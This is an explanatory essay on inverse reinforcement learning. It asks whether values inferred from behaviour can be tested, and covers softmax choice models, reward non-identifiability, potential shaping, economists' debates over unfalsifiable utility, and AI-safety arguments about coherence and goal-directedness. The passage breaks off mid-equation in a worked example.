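# Can Values Inferred from Behaviour Be Tested? Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Reward Terms

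## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what would count as testing it?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent values from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace how the two fields began separately and came to share most of their equations.

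An inferred reward function amounts to a claim about someone's values, and the claim may be false. A good fit to the data does not show whether the model has the features that would let anyone discover this.

### From rewards to behaviour

The usual framework is the Markov decision process. At each moment the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. The transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) give the chance that the action leads to each possible next state s′. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The states, actions and transition probabilities make up the environment. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a driver merging into heavy traffic at a motorway junction. The state would cover the positions and speeds of the nearby cars, and the actions include braking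 and gentle acceleration.

The rest describes the agent. The reward function r(s, a) gives the immediate payoff of an action in a state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward two steps ahead counts for γ² of the same reward now. The policy π(a | s) is the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. Following a policy from state s has a long-run value, which is the expected discounted total of the rewards:

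V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The long-run value of a particular action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′.

A driver who brakes loses some speed now but merges more safely a few seconds later. The Q-value of braking combines both effects in a single number. A perfectly optimal agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

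### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. According to *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), he defined it as finding the reward function from an agent's behaviour over time and a model of the environment. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell made the problem precise by assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal and asking which reward functions would make it so. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates the central result, which is that a policy is optimal for a reward function exactly when, in every state, following the policy is worth at least as much as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy. When the environment and the policy are known, this condition is a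 list of linear inequalities on the rewards.

These inequalities usually have many solutions, and one of them is always a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this surplus of solutions degeneracy, and proposed preferring reward functions that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals. This preference lets the algorithm return a single answer, but it adds no evidence for that answer, because the rejected reward functions also satisfy the inequalities. The data cannot break the tie because, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) notes, they contain states, actions and next states but not rewards.

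### Letting the agent be inconsistent

Perfect optimality is a poor description of people. Two people in the same observed state often do different things, and so does one person on two occasions. A model in which the best action has probability 1 has no room for that (exact ties aside), and a single odd choice contradicts it. The common remedy is the softmax choice model, in which better actions are likelier but not certain:

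π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ), where the sum runs over all available actions b.

The number σ sets the amount of noise. As σ shrinks towards zero the choice approaches perfect optimality, and as σ grows the agent comes closer to picking at random. The formula is easiest to use as a statement about odds. For any two actions a and b,

ln[ π(a | s) / π(b | s) ] = [ Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ] / σ.

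The left side is the log-odds of a against b, which an observer can estimate by counting choices. Softmax therefore lets the observer learn how strongly a person prefers one action to another, in units of σ, whereas perfect optimality reveals only which action ranks highest. This extra information comes entirely from the assumption about noise, so if people's inconsistency has some other shape, the inferred strengths will be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard some error of this kind as unavoidable, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science.

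The noise has two standard explanations. In the economists' version, each action's payoff gets a random boost that only the agent can see, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. If the boosts follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the observer sees softmax probabilities. In the machine-learning version, the agent chooses the probabilities directly and earns a bonus for spreading them out, equal to the entropy of the policy. Maximising value plus bonus makes the logarithm of each probability equal to Q/σ plus a constant, which is softmax again. Kang proves that with matching scales the two agents produce the same policy, so an observer cannot distinguish them using any record of states and actions. This is already a small case of two accounts of a mind, passing whims and a lasting taste for variety, that fit the same behaviour.

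*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes another variant, Boltzmann rationality, as one of the most common models in the field. Boltzmann rationality uses the same formula but computes Q as if the agent would act perfectly from the next step on. The variants are the same when a choice has no later consequences.

### Why not just copy the behaviour?

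A machine can learn to act like an expert without a reward function, because imitation learning fits a policy directly to pairs of states and actions. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do use a reward function, but they showed that their method performs close to the expert's level, as judged by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation, where false inferred preferences are acceptable if they help the machine imitate, from understanding someone's motives, which requires finding the preferences the person actually has.

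One reason to want the true reward is to predict behaviour in a changed environment. Arora and Doshi report Russell's argument that even a small change in the transition probabilities can make a copied policy useless, whereas the reward function still applies and the observer can use it to work out a new policy. Rawat and Rust give an example from public finance. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past records contain no example of Danes buying cars under a low tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut emissions. Copying observed behaviour could not have produced that forecast. But the forecast is reliable only if the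 inferred preferences are correct, and the simulation does not test whether they are.

The other reason is that a reward function ranks outcomes, so it can serve as a statement of what is worth pursuing. "Better off" in the Danish result means better by the inferred preferences. Engineers use the ranking as a target. Rawat and Rust describe a reward function with 360 million parameters, fitted to Google Maps data on 110 million trips, that covers how travellers trade off things like distance, traffic and scenery. They report that its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

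### A responder who turns down money

A hypothetical ultimatum game illustrates the difficulty. A proposer offers a responder some part of 10 units of money. If the responder accepts, both players get their shares. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. Suppose one responder faces a very long run of such offers, each from a different stranger who knows nothing of the earlier answers, so rejecting an offer cannot lead to better offers later. The state is the offer, and the actions are accepting and rejecting. Since the answer affects nothing later, the difference in Q between the two actions is the difference in immediate reward.

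| Offer (out of 10) | Long-run acceptance rate | Log-odds of accepting (about) | Best rate from money alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −3 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.27 | −1 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 5 | 0.85 |

A desire for money alone cannot explain this responder's rejections. A perfectly optimal responder who cared only about money would accept every offer, and a noisy one would sometimes reject, but not often enough. If accepting x units has reward wx and rejecting has reward 0, the log-odds of accepting are wx/σ. If the responder likes money, w is positive, so the log-odds are above zero and the acceptance rate exceeds one half for every offer. More noise moves the rates towards one half but never below it. The same holds if each extra unit matters less than the last, because one unit is still better than none. A negative w would produce the rejections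 at 1 and 2, but it would also mean that the responder dislikes money and mostly refuses an even split.

The last column of the table shows the best fit of a linear money term. Its w/σ is about 0.34, the maximum-likelihood value if each offer occurs equally often. The fit nearly matches the responder's acceptance rate at the middle offer, but at an offer of 1 it predicts 58 per cent acceptance, when the actual rate is 5 per cent.

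The obvious repair is to add a fairness term to the reward for accepting. If the modeller lets this term take whatever value each offer requires, the model fits the five rates exactly. It would fit any other five rates strictly between 0 and 1 just as well, including those of a responder who usually accepts insulting offers and rejects even splits, so the exact fit is not evidence that the responder values fairness.

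### Fit, identification, testability and prediction

The question is hard to answer partly because "the model works" can mean several things. A value model is a reward function together with an assumption about how that reward produces behaviour. It fits if the policy it implies matches the observed one. This is the weakest kind of success. If the agent is assumed to be perfectly optimal, a reward of zero everywhere fits any record of behaviour, so fit alone can't distinguish the agent's real reward from the others that fit.

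A reward function is identifiable if only one candidate is consistent with the observed policy and the model's assumptions. This can happen simply because there are as many unknown rewards as free probabilities in the policy, which Rawat and Rust describe as the exactly identified case. If the reward of rejecting is fixed at 0 and the noise σ at 1, for example, the responder's rewards for accepting are uniquely −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. Different acceptance rates would have given five different numbers, just as uniquely, so no set of rates could have counted against the model. Rawat and Rust also warn that if the reward the modeller fixed in advance is wrong, the estimates of the others will be wrong too, and the fit will still be perfect.

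A model is testable only if it rules something out. The money-only model is testable, and the responder's behaviour refutes it. A more promising model says that each extra unit raises the log-odds of accepting by the same amount. Most sets of five rates would break that rule, but the responder's rates fit it, with the log-odds rising by about 2 per unit. The rule could still fail on a case outside the table, such as an offer of 5 units when the sum is doubled to 20. If the responder reacts to the number of units, the acceptance rate should stay at 99 per cent. If the responder reacts to the share, 5 out of 20 is equivalent to 2.5 out of 10, and the same straight line for the log-odds gives 50 per cent. The original rates fit both explanations equally well because the sum was always 10, so the share changed only when the number of units did.

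The remaining test is to predict held-out situations, meaning choices or environments that the modeller did not use in fitting. Ziebart and colleagues, in work that Rawat and Rust cite, predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in a held-out sample. Predicting new trips through the same environment tests whether a model has merely memorised its data, but it cannot distinguish between reward functions that imply the same policy there, because their predictions for the new trips are also the same. Amin and Singh show how observing the agent in a second environment can separate such reward functions, by eliminating one that fitted the first environment perfectly.

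For the responder, such a change might be an offer of 1 unit picked by a lottery instead of a proposer. A fairness term with a separate free value for each offer in the table gives no prediction here. The modeller first has to say whether the term depends on the amounts, the proposer's intentions or something else. The responder's next answer could then prove the model wrong.

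## Why does some reward function fit any behaviour, and is the theory then empty?

A modeller can write down a reward function that fits any policy in any environment, not just the responder's five acceptance rates, and it usually takes a single line. The simplest such reward is easy to dismiss, but related ones are harder to dismiss. Economists since the 1930s, and AI researchers more recently, have argued over whether the existence of these rewards leaves the theory with any content.

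### Three rewards that fit

The simplest reward gives every action in every state the same number, which makes every policy optimal, as Ng and Russell's zero reward does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, calls the zero reward silly. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), a paper on the agency of groups, similarly observes that anything counts as an agent that pursues a constant utility. This description makes no real predictions, so it cannot make false ones.

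A constant reward fits any behaviour if the agent is perfectly optimal, because every action is then equally good and the agent may choose any of them. A softmax agent, however, picks actions with equal Q-values equally often. A constant reward makes all the Q-values in a state equal, so the responder would accept half of all offers, whatever their size. The observed acceptance rates run from 5 to 99 per cent, so under softmax the data refute the constant reward.

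A better construction rewards the agent for doing what it did. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, we can give that action a reward of 1 and every other action a reward of 0. The agent then earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can earn more, and a policy that takes a different action in any state loses the reward there. The observed policy is therefore the only optimal one, whereas the constant reward fits every policy equally well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe both rewards in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* and note that any positive number would work in place of the 1.

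This reward works only if the agent always does the same thing in the same state. It fails for a responder who accepts an offer of 3 on Monday and rejects the same offer on Tuesday. The modeller can fix this by letting the reward depend on the entire history so far. Tuesday's history differs from Monday's, so each history again has one observed action, and the modeller can assign that action a reward of 1. Alternatively, the modeller can keep the reward independent of history and model choices with softmax, but then rewards of 0 and 1 are too coarse. In the ultimatum game they allow only three values for the log-odds of accepting, 1/σ, 0 and −1/σ, and the responder's five offers need five different values.

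The third construction uses a finer scale. Its reward is the logarithm of the observed probability, times the noise σ:

r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s).

This reproduces any softmax policy exactly, and the proof is short. For a softmax agent, with the entropy bonus counted in, the long-run value of a state is V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where the sum runs over the actions. Guess that V is zero in every state. The future then adds nothing to the value of any action, so

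Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · 0 = σ ln π(a | s),

V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ) = σ ln Σ π(a | s) = σ ln 1 = 0.

Zero satisfies the equation for V, and it is the only solution because γ is less than 1. The softmax formula divides exp(Q/σ), which equals π(a | s), by the sum of these probabilities over all actions, which is 1, so it gives back the policy the modeller started from.

The value is zero because the agent's negative rewards and its entropy bonus cancel. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so every action has a negative reward, and rare actions have the most negative. At an offer of 1, with σ = 1, the reward is about −3.00 for accepting and about −0.05 for rejecting. The responder accepts 5 per cent of the time, so the average reward is about −0.20. The entropy bonus is about 0.20.

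Cao and colleagues prove a more general theorem, in which the modeller may assign any values to the states (called potential shaping). The reward above is the case where all those values are zero. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same logarithm to describe every reward compatible with a policy. The theorem requires every action to have some chance of occurring. If the responder never accepted an offer of 1, the logarithm would be minus infinity. This exception hardly saves the theory from being empty, because a reward of −20 gives an acceptance rate of about two in a billion, which we could not distinguish from never in any realistic record.

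The proof needs a small change for Boltzmann rationality, where the agent chooses as if it will act perfectly from the next step on. The modeller divides each action's probability by the largest action probability in the same state before taking the logarithm. The best action in every state then has reward zero, so perfect future play is worth zero, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

### How a free term absorbs everything

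Nobody would offer the logarithm of a probability as a theory of what a person values. The trouble is that a respectable-looking theory can contain it. Suppose the reward is a sum of two parts,

r(s, a) = b(s, a) + f(s, a),

where the base b is something with a meaning, such as the money an action brings, and f is a free term that the modeller calls fairness. Pick any base. Then set

f(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s) − b(s, a).

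The base cancels, the total is σ ln π(a | s), and the fit is perfect. This argument used no property of b, so it works for every base. A base that rewards accepting odd-numbered offers and punishes accepting even ones fits as well as money does. The highest likelihood the model can reach is therefore the same for every base, so the data provide no evidence about b.

In the ultimatum game, with σ fixed at 1 and the reward for rejecting at 0, as before, the total reward for accepting must equal the log-odds of accepting. The modeller can assign any reward to the money and set the fairness term to the remainder.

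| Offer | Total reward needed | Fairness term if money is worth +1 per unit | Fairness term if money is worth +2 per unit | Fairness term if money is worth −1 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | −5 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 10 |

All three versions imply the same acceptance rates. If money is worth +1, the fairness term looks sensible, because the penalty grows as the offer gets meaner and vanishes at an even split. A researcher could easily publish that column as a measurement of the responder's sense of fairness. At +2 the term is a penalty of 5 for accepting any offer, however fair, and pride or the bother of collecting the money would explain it equally well. At −1 the responder dislikes money but likes generous treatment so much that he usually takes the money anyway. Five acceptance rates cannot determine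 six unknowns (five fairness values and the worth of money), and here they do not even determine whether money has positive or negative worth.

Most readers will still find the first column more plausible than the last. They are probably right, but they are relying on other experience that people like money, since nothing in the table favours the first column.

Choosing the smallest fairness term that fits the behaviour, so that money explains as much as it can, gives different answers depending on how "smallest" is defined. Minimising the sum of the squared fairness values makes money worth about 0.64 per unit. Minimising the sum of their absolute sizes gives 0.75. Minimising how much the term varies from offer to offer gives 2, since a constant −5 does not vary at all. All three rules sound sensible, but their estimates of how much the responder cares about money differ by up to a factor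 of about three. Belomestny and colleagues use their own least-squares rule to select one reward from all the compatible ones, and they state that it picks a representative and does not remove the ambiguity.

More data won't separate the two terms either, because an agent's behaviour in any environment depends only on their sum. Even if an observer knew the responder's true total reward for every possible action, any base term would still fit, since some free term would make up the difference. Observing new environments can help determine the total, but it can't show how much of the total is money and how much is fairness unless the modeller restricts the fairness term.

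### The charge that the theory explains nothing

Economists reached a similar conclusion. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1937 that "all types of observable behavior might conceivably result" from the assumption that people maximise utility. Forty years later, Amartya Sen objected that economists reason circularly when they explain behaviour by preferences and define preferences by behaviour. Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, quotes them both and concludes that utility maximisation is strictly unfalsifiable. He does not call it a tautology, since it would be false if people maximised nothing, even though no behaviour would reveal this.

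Hodgson separates utility from payoff, by which he means a reward such as money whose size everyone in a game can see. Payoff maximisation is falsifiable, and experiments have falsified it. He cites studies across many cultures, some by Herbert Gintis, in which players of the ultimatum game often did not maximise their payoff. The same experiments cannot falsify utility maximisation, because the modeller may put whatever is needed into utility. In Hodgson's example, if someone prefers an option worth $4 to one worth $5, an economist can always suppose that this person enjoys losing or likes to see others win.

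Defenders of the theory reply that inconsistent choices would refute it. Hodgson asks how anyone would recognise one. A diner who takes steak over fish one day and fish over steak another day may have seen an alarming television report about beef in between, so the two choices were not between the same things. (Philosophers can protect moral theories by redescribing outcomes in the same way.)

The charge is correct about utility with no restrictions, and the absorption proof is a mathematical version of it. But Hodgson also says that the theory's claimed predictive success comes from its being unfalsifiable, since one can contrive preferences to fit any data. This confuses fit with prediction. Contrived preferences fit choices already observed. If the person who took the $4 really enjoys losing, she should also take $3 over $4 tomorrow, but she may not. If she doesn't, an economist who keeps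 the story has made a false prediction, and one who replaces it never made a prediction, so flexibility can't produce a run of successful forecasts.

Hodgson is more convincing when he asks where successful forecasts come from. Gary Becker claimed that standard rationality assumptions generate testable predictions about human behaviour, and Hodgson answers that all of these predictions depend on assumptions beyond utility maximisation. The absorption proof would lead one to expect this. A successful prediction is still a real success, but it should be credited to the extra assumptions. Hodgson also mentions experiments which suggested that rats, like people, have downward-sloping demand curves, meaning that they take less of a good as its price rises. He treats the theory's application to animals as a sign that it has little content. But the rats could have failed to show that pattern, so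 whatever model predicted it had some content.

### Does maximisation need to explain?

Gintis accepted much of the criticism but denied that it damaged the theory. In a 2015 paper, he and Dirk Helbing wrote that the rational choice model "expresses but does not explain individual preferences". If a person's choices are consistent, an economist can represent them by a utility function without claiming that the person is trying to maximise anything. The legal scholar Richard Posner had similarly said in 1980 that economic rationality concerned consequences and not states of mind.

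This defence of the mathematics works, since there is nothing wrong with a compact way of writing down what someone does. But a summary is useful only if it is shorter or easier to work with than what it summarises, and the rewards in this section do badly by that standard. The logarithmic reward replaces five acceptance rates with five logarithms, and a money term plus a free fairness term needs six numbers to express five rates. The straight-line rule for the log-odds needs only two numbers, a slope and a starting point.

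The defence also limits what the reward can tell us. If the reward only expresses the choices, then a fairness term in it is just a label, and we can't conclude from it that the responder rejects low offers because they are unfair. Such a reward is enough for a machine that only has to imitate the responder, but not for anyone who wants to know what he values. Hodgson quotes Ronald Coase, who said in 1977 that being told people maximise utility gives no insight into why they do what they do. Someone who holds Gintis's position accepts this but still uses the mathematics.

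### Forbidding changes of taste

Another response is to forbid the free term. In *De Gustibus* (1977), Stigler and Becker refused to explain behaviour by differences in tastes. Since nobody can observe tastes, an economist allowed to invoke them could account for any outcome, and the account would explain nothing. They proposed to treat tastes as fixed and look for the causes of behaviour in measurable things like prices and incomes. Mises Daily quotes their claim that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people."

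Stigler and Becker's rule limits how a modeller can explain behaviour in the ultimatum game. Suppose a second responder, in another town, accepts an offer of 3 only 27 per cent of the time, while the first accepts it 73 per cent of the time. A modeller with a free term can simply say that the second responder cares more about fairness. Under the rule, both responders have the same reward function, so the modeller has to find a difference in their circumstances, perhaps in income or in what they know about the proposer, and then check whether it predicts the answers of other responders, which it may not.

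The assumption that everyone shares the same tastes is hard to believe as a statement of fact. Defenders treat it as a rule of method, under which economists proceed as if it were true to see how much they can explain. That is reasonable as long as nobody later cites the results as facts about what people value.

The other problem is that the free term can come back under another name. Most people would say that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and prefers vanilla this year has changed tastes. Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker rule out such changes by definition when they call them changes in "consumption capital", roughly a stock of past experience that alters what a person gets out of a good. The editor of the *American Economic Review* had a similar worry about their draft, and wrote to them that the parts on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to generate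 any refutable hypotheses.

Whether that objection succeeds depends on how the economist measures the stock. If consumption capital in music is the number of hours a person has listened, then two people with equal hours and equal incomes should respond alike to a change in ticket prices, and a survey could show that they don't. If the economist instead sets the stock to whatever value explains this year's purchases, it can fit any purchases, just as a free fairness term can fit any behaviour.

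### A robot that only twitches

Researchers in AI safety have had much the same dispute about machines. It concerns coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent does best, by its own standards, if it puts consistent numbers on the things it cares about and maximises their expected total. For example, an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples would pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with. Some people took these arguments to show that a very capable AI system will pursue goals, which would be dangerous if they were the wrong goals.

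Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the arguments do not show this. A robot that just twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does after each possible history of the world and 0 to anything else, yet nobody would say that it is pursuing a goal. This utility function is the reward for doing what was done, with histories in place of states. An observer therefore learns nothing about what a system will do from knowing only that it maximises some utility function, with no limit on which one. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise grants that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it applies to histories of actions.

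Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, has two replies. The first is that Shah argues about logical implication, but probability is what matters. A hypothesis can make some behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible. This is true, and it corrects a common overstatement of the unfalsifiability charge. Suppose one hypothesis gives a 90 per cent chance that a responder's acceptance rates rise steadily from the lowest offer to the highest, and another treats all 120 possible orderings of the five rates as equally likely. Neither hypothesis rules out any ordering, but the rates do rise steadily, which favours the first by 108 to 1.

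Calculating that number, though, required specifying in advance how likely each pattern was under each hypothesis. The hypothesis that the responder maximises some reward function can't provide those probabilities unless someone also specifies which reward functions are likely, as a Bayesian comparison of flexible and rigid models requires. Grace does add an assumption of this kind. She expects that AI systems with anything like preferences will start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, and will seldom end up with a taste for one exact sequence of twitches. She may well be right, but this is a claim about how people build AI systems and doesn't follow from the coherence theorems, so Shah's narrower point that the theorems alone are not enough still stands.

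Grace's second reply is that coherence limits combinations of behaviour and inner preferences, so an observer who can think of preferences that would excuse the behaviour hasn't shown that the actual combination is coherent. She describes a software assistant that offers $5 a week for a gym membership, agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. It may like agreeing to things, and then nothing has gone wrong. But if it wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it is failing by its own standards, and either the assistant or its makers have a reason to fix it.

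This reply adds a new kind of evidence, about what goes on inside the agent, which could rule out a reward function that fits the behaviour. But it is hard to say what an inner preference is, as Grace acknowledges. In a footnote, she suggests that part of a system counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This criterion is still about behaviour, although it covers what the system would do in many situations and not only what it did in one.

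### What would the agent do if things were different?

This suggests another way to restore the theory's content, which is to ask what the agent would do in situations that never came up. Perhaps the excuses work only because the observer sees so little, and none would fit if he also knew this counterfactual behaviour.

Knowing some counterfactuals does not stop a utility function from fitting the robot's behaviour perfectly. Shah's construction already assumes that the observer knows what the robot would do after every history, including those that never happen. Each extra fact of this kind sets one more value of the utility function.

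Changing the consequences of actions is more effective. The proof that the logarithmic reward gives every state a value of zero does not use the transition probabilities, so if the environment changes and that reward stays the same, every state still has a value of zero and the policy does not change. The same is true of the reward of 1 for whatever was done. Both constructions therefore predict that the agent will act exactly as before, whatever its actions now lead to. Suppose the brakes of the driver merging into traffic lose most of their power. Either kind of reward, fitted to his earlier driving, predicts that he will brake at the same moments and with the same pressure as before. If he notices the fault and starts to brake earlier, his behaviour refutes both rewards.

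Most people respond to consequences, so this test would eliminate these rewards in many cases. The issue also matters in practice, because Cao and colleagues note that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a large family of methods, assumes that an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This is equivalent to giving all states the same value, and they conclude that many of these methods implicitly treat the agent as myopic.

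But the test works only if the modeller holds the reward fixed. A modeller can always call driving with weak brakes a new state and give the free term new values for it. Even if the reward stays fixed, the test applies only to the total reward. It can show that the driver cares about what his actions lead to, but not how much he cares about safety and how much about courtesy to other drivers if one of those is a free term.

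*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines goal-directedness in terms of prediction. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a desire to the extent that ascribing one helps predict what the system does. The paper takes a given utility function, models agents that pursue it at every level of competence, and scores a policy by how well the best of these models predicts it. Constant utilities score poorly under this rule. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that unqualified behavioural definitions are too permissive. It also reports that a system is never goal-directed towards a utility it cannot affect, so a mouse in a grid with no cheese scores zero for wanting cheese.

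The twitching robot is a harder case, because a utility of 1 for whatever it does predicts it perfectly and so scores as high as any utility could. The definition avoids absurd verdicts only if someone excludes such utilities from the candidates. A policy that minimises a utility as well as it can can also score as high as one that maximises it, so *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests making the score negative when a policy does worse than random choice. If all five offers are equally common, the responder earns about 2.3 units per offer and a coin-flipper would earn 1.5, so by that rule the responder is positively directed towards money. That result holds when money is the only term considered. With a free fairness term added, the money term can again have either sign.

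### The framework and the models built in it

In much of their argument, these camps use the same name for both a framework and a specific model. The claim that people maximise some reward function belongs to a framework for writing down models. A specific model specifies which reward functions are allowed. Hodgson grants that utility maximisation may be useful as a framework, or as a starting point for more particular analysis, and that science needs some propositions it can't falsify, such as the principle that every event has a cause. His criticism does not apply to a specific model that could have failed, such as the responder's straight line.

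The framework rules out more as the modeller restricts what the reward may depend on. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows this for preferences over entire histories. It starts from the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which require among other things that preferences be complete and not run in circles. Given these axioms, a reward always exists if it may depend on the complete past, because the reward for the latest event can be defined as the change in utility it brings. Bowling and colleagues call this result trivial. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action needs a fifth axiom, about delay. Suppose someone faces an even chance of a holiday or a visit to the dentist, and one of the two will come with a dull day of waiting first. In its simplest form, without discounting, the axiom requires her not to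 care which one that is. Many people would prefer the wait to come before the dentist, and their preferences violate the axiom.

This axiom restricts preferences, which an observer could ask about. It restricts behaviour much less, because the logarithmic reward also depends only on the present state and action, and it fits any policy whose choices depend only on the present state. It excludes only a responder whose answer depends on something outside the state. If he accepted an offer of 3 more readily just after an insulting offer of 1, a model whose state is the current offer would fail, even with the free term. That failure would show that the modeller described the state badly, but would give no information about what the responder values. The modeller could add the previous offer to the state and fit everything again.

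A more specific model is easier to prove wrong. Suppose a diner chooses steak over fish 73 per cent of the time, and fish over chicken 73 per cent of the time. If the reward of a dish depends only on the dish, the log-odds add up. They are about 1 for each pair, so they should be about 2 for steak over chicken, which means she should choose steak 88 per cent of the time. If she chose it only 60 per cent of the time, that model would be wrong. A model that let the reward of steak depend on what else was on the menu could fit the 60 per cent by giving steak a different reward when the alternative was chicken.

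## What does a complete record of behaviour determine about the reward?

Even a perfect record of behaviour, which gives the exact probability of every action in every state, leaves part of a softmax agent's reward unknown. This is true even if the observer also knows that the agent is softmax and knows the transition probabilities, the noise σ and the discount factor γ. Real records are short and noisy, but a long enough record of a softmax agent can approach a perfect one because, as Cao and colleagues point out, such an agent takes every action from time to time. As long as the agent can get from any state to any other, an observer who watches for long enough can work out both the policy and the transition probabilities by counting.

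### Potential shaping

Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ imply the same policy for this agent exactly when some function Φ, which gives a number to each state, satisfies

r₂(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

in every state and for every action. Adding a term of this kind is potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. The theorem says that shaping never changes the policy and that no other change to the reward leaves the policy alone.

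To prove that shaping changes nothing, guess that the long-run value of each state falls by its potential, so that V₂(s) = V₁(s) − Φ(s). The Φ(s′) terms then cancel, and

Q₂(s, a) = r₂(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s).

The Q-value of every action in the state falls by the same amount, Φ(s). Softmax depends only on differences between Q-values, so the action probabilities don't change. The state's value therefore also falls by Φ(s), which confirms the guess, and Kang shows that these equations have only one solution.

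For the other half, take logarithms of the softmax formula and rearrange:

r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

This equation holds for every reward that produces the policy π, each with its own V. Subtracting the equation for one such reward from the equation for another cancels the logarithms, so the two rewards differ only by potential shaping, with Φ = V₁ − V₂. V can take any values, and setting them all to zero gives the log-probability reward.

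Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent facts. This leaves n degrees of freedom in the rewards, one for each state. One of these degrees of freedom is harmless, because a constant potential adds the same number to every reward.

Potential shaping offsets a gain in reward with later penalties. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 10 in one state and 0 everywhere else. Shaping then adds 9 to the reward for entering that state, subtracts 1 for each further step there, and subtracts 10 for leaving. Discounted back to the moment of entry, the penalties total exactly 9 however long the agent stays, so it has no reason to enter more often, or to leave sooner, than it did before.

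Economists and computer scientists reached the theorem separately. John Rust wrote about the identification problem in 1994, and Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only thing choice data leave undetermined. Engineers often add bonus rewards to help a machine learn, and Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell arrived at shaping in 1999 by asking which bonuses leave the best policies unchanged. Cao and colleagues later gave the complete result for softmax agents in the language of machine learning. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman had raised the underlying question in 1964, when he asked whether an observer could use a controller's optimal behaviour to recover the costs it was minimising.

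The theorem also implies that all the rewards that fit give the same differences between plans from a given starting state, because shaping changes the total discounted reward of each of those plans by the same amount, −Φ of that state. Skalse and Abate conclude that a perfect record of a softmax or Boltzmann-rational agent is enough to rank every possible policy in the environment where the observer watched it. They call the remaining ambiguity unproblematic for anyone who will use the reward only there, but it becomes a problem when the environment changes.

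### The locked door

Suppose an agent in state A can either stay where it is or move through a door to state B. Both actions have a reward of 0. B is permanent, offers nothing to choose between and pays 1 a step. With γ at 0.9, being in B is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so moving has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying has a Q-value of 0.9 V(A), because the agent will face the same choice again at the next step. With σ at 1, the value of A therefore solves

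V(A) = ln( e⁹ + e^(0.9 V(A)) ),

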